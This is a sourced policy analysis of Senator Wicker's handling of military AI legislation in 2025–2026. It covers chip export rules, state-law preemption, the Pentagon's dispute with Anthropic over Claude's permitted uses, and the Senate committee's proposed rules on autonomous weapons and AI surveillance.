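Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on Wicker's committee, introduced the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act) in August 2025. It would have required makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American customers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". Companies applying for an export license would have had to certify that they had given US buyers first refusal and had no backlog of American orders.

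Wicker put the measure in his substitute amendment of 4 September, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). That amendment brought it into the bill the Senate passed.

Banks and his Democratic co-sponsor, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, argued that American firms were waiting months for chips while Chinese companies bought them. Warren said the measure would especially help small businesses and startups, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Senate leaders to keep the measure.

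The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, disagreed. Its *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025), copied to Wicker and Reed, warned that the requirements would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce" and reduce the sales that pay for research. The bill itself lends this warning some support. It stated that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply", and if so, the leading chipmakers would nearly always have a backlog of American orders and might be unable to sell to China at all. A supporter could reply that blocking those sales during a shortage is the purpose of the measure.

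The White House also opposed the measure. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) recounts that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. The administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets, and its recent deals on sales to China would have conflicted with the measure. Sacks argued that China was quickly reducing its dependence on US chips and that tight export controls could let Huawei take over the market.

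*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the measure to the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule on chip exports. The comparison is awkward for Wicker because in May he had praised President Trump for blocking a Biden-era chip rule, almost certainly the same one, and four months later he carried the measure.

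Wicker may have seen no conflict, since limiting who can buy American chips is different from deciding which buyers come first. He may also have included the measure as a favor to a committee member. His September substitute contained 49 amendments, 20 from Republicans, 20 from Democrats and 9 from both. Including the measure shows that he was willing to put it before the Senate despite the industry's objections, but not how strongly he supported it.

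The House bill did not contain the measure, and the negotiators left it out. White House opposition probably contributed to that decision too. Congress instead enacted limits on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and other sensitive technologies, with $150 million a year for two years to run the program. Warren welcomed the limits but voted against the final bill.

### The fight over state AI laws

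The other large dispute was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In July the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from the president's tax bill. In November, after both chambers had passed their defense bills, House Republican leaders considered reviving the idea in the final text. On 18 November President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and warned that state rules threatened economic growth from AI.

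Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, supported a moratorium, as did the US Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology companies. They feared that companies would have to follow dozens of conflicting state laws, which could slow investment and help China catch up.

Members of both parties opposed the moratorium on state AI regulation. Reed told Semafor that states had to take the lead because Washington had not passed suitable legislation. A person familiar with the talks said Democrats treated the moratorium as a "red line", according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025). State attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing it, and more than 270 state lawmakers also opposed it, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

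Some Republicans who worried about a patchwork of state laws still did not want to cancel them without a replacement. Rob Wittman of Virginia, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress first needed a thoughtful framework with guardrails. Rounds, whose subcommittee handles cybersecurity for Wicker, said the states handled local concerns well and that Congress might borrow some of their ideas. A single national standard would resolve the conflicts among state laws, but the opponents' strongest point was that a moratorium alone would have left many uses of AI with no specific rules.

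Wicker stayed out of the argument in public. He declined to comment to Semafor on 19 November, and the next day he said he hadn't "been focusing on" the issue, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. He must have voted to remove the moratorium in July, since Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. But Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, also voted to remove it, so the vote is weak evidence of anyone's opinion. Wicker's call in May for a "light touch" is also inconclusive, because a senator can want few rules and still think that states should be free to write them.

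He may have said little for tactical reasons. He needed Democratic votes for the final bill, and Reed expected party leaders to settle the question anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on 2 December that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. The negotiators left preemption out, and President Trump said he would issue an executive order instead.

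### What Wicker said about the bill

When the Senate passed its version on 9 October, Wicker said the bill had two themes, "rebuild and reform". He mentioned drones, shipbuilding, low-cost weapons and faster procurement, but not AI. Reed listed AI among the technologies the bill would invest in. Both statements appear in Seapower's *SASC Chairman Wicker and Ranking Member Reed Praise Senate Passage* (2025).

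Eight days later, Wicker (2025) described the same two goals to Mississippi readers in *Annual defense legislation passed by Senate good for Mississippi, nation*. He mentioned AI only as a benefit to the state, writing that the bill supported Mississippi's AI programs, including work on tools to defend against drone attacks.

Wicker spoke in the Senate just before the final vote on 17 December (Congressional Record, 2025). He devoted the main policy passage of his speech to acquisition, saying that the bill contained many elements of his FORGED Act and calling the result "the most sweeping upgrades to DOD's business practices in 60 years". He did not mention AI. The closest he came was to say that Americans were already building the technology to meet new threats and that his reforms would help the Pentagon use it.

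His press release that day, *Chairman Wicker* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025), follows the same pattern. Wicker's quoted remarks don't mention AI, and the long list of benefits for Mississippi below them has one AI item, $10 million for Army systems that would use AI to identify drone swarms and help soldiers shoot them down.

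## What has happened since the law was signed

Five of the law's main AI deadlines fell between April and August 2026. The Defense Department does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it met any of them. This is only weak evidence of delay, because Congress required reports to congressional committees, not to the public.

| Deadline | What was due | Whom the department had to tell |
|---|---|---|
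| 1 April | AI Futures Steering Committee set up | Nobody, until the committee's report in January 2027 |
| 1 April | AI sandbox task force set up | Congress, at the August briefing |
| 1 June | Model assessment team set up | Congress, within 30 days |
| 16 June | Update on security rules for AI the department buys | Congress |
| 1 August | Briefing on the sandbox task force's goals | Congress |

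Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of 30 June, no public materials showed whether the steering committee existed or had met. They do not find this alarming in itself, since the department did not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. They describe the June deadlines for the assessment team and the security update as opportunities for Congress to ask questions, but do not say whether the department met those deadlines.

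The defense committees should know if the assessment team was late, because they would not have received the briefing due by early July. They might have to ask to find out whether the steering committee was late.

In March, before the deadline, Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican on Wicker's committee, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth requesting a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the steering committee. He suggested topics related to AI competition with China. Basumallik and colleagues find the letter encouraging because sustained interest from even one member of Congress can keep a steering committee like this among the department's priorities. They do not say whether Banks got his briefing.

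The steering committee's report in January 2027 will be the public's first real check.

### Hegseth's AI strategy

Hegseth issued his own AI strategy in a memo on 9 January 2026, three weeks after President Trump signed the law. He wrote "Speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

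He also ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). In a speech at SpaceX that month, he dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", PBS reported.

There is a serious argument for deploying military AI quickly. Defense officials say that AI must help US forces make decisions faster than opposing militaries (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If an enemy's software finds targets in minutes and a US staff needs hours, spending a year perfecting a testing framework could lead to deaths. Safety reviews can easily overlook this risk because nobody files an incident report when a tool arrives too late.

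In the memo, Hegseth prejudged one of the decisions the law left to the department, though he did not openly contradict the law. Section 1513 requires officials to weigh speed against security, and the memo came out five months before the first update on that work was due. His sentence was about alignment, not hackers, but an official who read both documents would have little doubt that he preferred speed. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed and think Congress may have to be "dogged" in checking that it takes the security risks seriously.

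The department planned a fast release of GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool, to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. That many users would easily pass the 500-user threshold for assessment in section 1533. If the tool also met the law's other conditions, the department would have to assess it, but not until January 2028.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Within weeks, the "any lawful use" policy led to a confrontation with Anthropic, one of the four AI developers that won contracts in July 2025. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Claude was the only advanced commercial model of its kind on the department's classified networks, according to Fox News' *Pentagon audit*.

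On 24 February, Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", essentially blacklisting it, unless it let the military use Claude as it saw fit. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm that Friday. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) explained that the department could also have invoked the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to tailor Claude to the military's needs. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the department would have been treating a company it called too risky to buy from as too important to lose.

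Pentagon officials argued that the military could not depend on a private company that rules out some lawful uses of its technology. Hegseth compared it to being told that the military could not use a particular aircraft for a mission. The comparison has some force, because elected governments, not their suppliers, are supposed to decide how a country fights. But a manufacturer may know best where its product is unreliable, and a limit on what a model can safely do is more like an aircraft's maximum speed than a veto on its missions. Anthropic's two restrictions could be read as either safety limits or vetoes.

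Before the deadline, Wicker said of the dispute, "I think that's going to be resolved," according to Axios. He added, "If Anthropic doesn't choose to follow this business plan, there are other sources."

He was wrong about the resolution. His second remark fits his long-standing wish for the department to have several competing suppliers, and it suggests he saw the matter largely as a choice of vendor. He did not say in either remark whether the military should use AI for the two purposes Anthropic had refused. The remarks also do not show what he thought of the supply chain label, because Hegseth had not yet applied it.

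Hegseth ordered the label on 27 February. Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said the same day that the decision "weakens free enterprise, harms innovation, and makes Americans less safe". He called Anthropic's limits "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

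The department then formally notified lawmakers that Anthropic's products posed "a significant supply chain risk", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Thirty-five former military officials, industry advocates and business leaders wrote to Wicker, Reed and other congressional leaders on 5 March, asking them to investigate the label and the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026).

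Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, questioned Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, at a hearing of one of the committee's subcommittees. Kelly asked why the department had labeled Anthropic a risk while US troops were using Claude, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*.

The department had other sources of AI, as Wicker had said. In May it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing the company's tools. In October, Vincent described the dispute as still open.

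The 2026 act would probably not have settled the matter even if the department had already carried it out. Congress told the department to set standards for AI models but did not say what limits a company may put on its own product or whether the department should accept them.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in national security. He gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures to ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Buying from several vendors is a sensible response to the events of February, because it would make the department less vulnerable to a dispute with any one of them.

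The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The assessment team, which must also write guidelines for evaluating future models, has until June 2027 to finish its framework. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone will coordinate the two efforts. If nobody does, the department could spend eight months buying models under new procedures before it has standards for judging them. The team could avoid this by publishing interim guidelines, and the law does not prohibit it from finishing early.

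President Trump also told the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023. This could weaken section 1061, which requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the directive. If the department relaxes the directive's reviews, it will need fewer waivers and send Congress fewer notices. The 2024 act would still require a briefing to Congress on the rewrite, but only within 30 days after the change is made.

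### The committee's bill for fiscal year 2027

Wicker's committee finished its next bill on 10 June, five days after President Trump signed the memorandum. The vote was 18–9, compared with 26–1 a year earlier. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said he could not support the bill unless the war in Iran ended or Congress authorized it, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*.

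Some web pages wrongly attribute this bill's AI rules to the 2026 act, which does not contain them. The committee proposed these rules in June 2026:

- **Human responsibility.** Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and nobody may use AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment".
- **Nuclear weapons.** The department may not use AI to decide to launch or detonate one.
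- **Domestic monitoring.** The department may not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.
- **Incident repository.** The department must keep central records of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The committee said human responsibility would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would also have to include a fail-safe that allows manual control and keep records of how it selected its targets. If an autonomous drone attacked an ambulance, investigators could use those records to find out what it had mistaken the ambulance for.

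The committee would also turn the directive's review process into law, with standards for testing. The president's memorandum makes this more important, because the department can rewrite its own directive but could not drop a requirement that Congress had enacted. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at a conference in June that an individual Pentagon policy was not enough. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security agreed that there should be a law, but wanted a general framework that leaves the department free to move quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

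The rules address the same two subjects as Anthropic's restrictions, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links them to the dispute. But they are looser on weapons, because the committee would permit fully autonomous weapons if people had exercised "appropriate" judgment in designing and deploying them, whereas Anthropic had refused to let Claude run such weapons at all. Liang writes that the committee largely endorsed the department's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

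The committee also left out a ban on using AI to help choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed in a separate bill. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The department's operational testing office would have to check that autonomous systems work against enemies who adapt, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

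The committee promoted AI in the same bill. It told the department to set up an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed" and to write security standards for them. It also proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, though accounts differ on whether creating it would be mandatory or optional.

### Who wrote the rules, and what Wicker said

Most of the language on autonomous weapons and military AI came from Democrats. Liang traces it to a bill that Reed and Coons introduced on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its work. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly with adding the provision on lethal force. Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican,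 also sponsored a section requiring the department to study whether relying on AI erodes soldiers' essential skills.

The committee's Republican majority accepted the Reed–Coons language into the base text, the draft that members then amended. That would have been difficult if Wicker, the chairman, had objected, so he was probably at least willing to allow it. He may have agreed with the language, or he may have wanted Democratic votes, which the war in Iran had made scarce that year. As in 2025, his formal sponsorship adds little evidence of his own view. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists him as the senator who reported the bill on 15 June.

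In the remarks that Breaking Defense quoted, Wicker said the bill would "pave the way for a manufacturing revival" on a scale not seen since the Second World War. He did not mention the AI rules in those remarks. His emphasis was much the same as in 2025, although AI now had a far larger place in his committee's bill.

### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on 5 June. It would require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and AI, but leave it more of the details to decide. It would also create a system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was an attempt to make the department's leaders legally responsible for telling Congress when a model operates outside legal bounds.

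On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defense policy bill over the war in Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later, the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

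While the bill was stalled, senators kept proposing AI measures. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that some sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI. In October Banks and Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the department within 72 hours if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The companies would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. These duties would fit the security framework in section 1513, which also addresses the danger of theft by insiders.

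On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step toward passing the defense bill in a year-end package with temporary government funding. He said the bill had "come together" well enough to pass if attached to another bill, and that the text of a deal could appear that weekend, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Senators were still negotiating over military funding and limits on operations against Iran, and the government would shut down on 11 December if they failed to agree. The AI rules were therefore still proposals. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and members will have to start again with a Democratic majority in the House.
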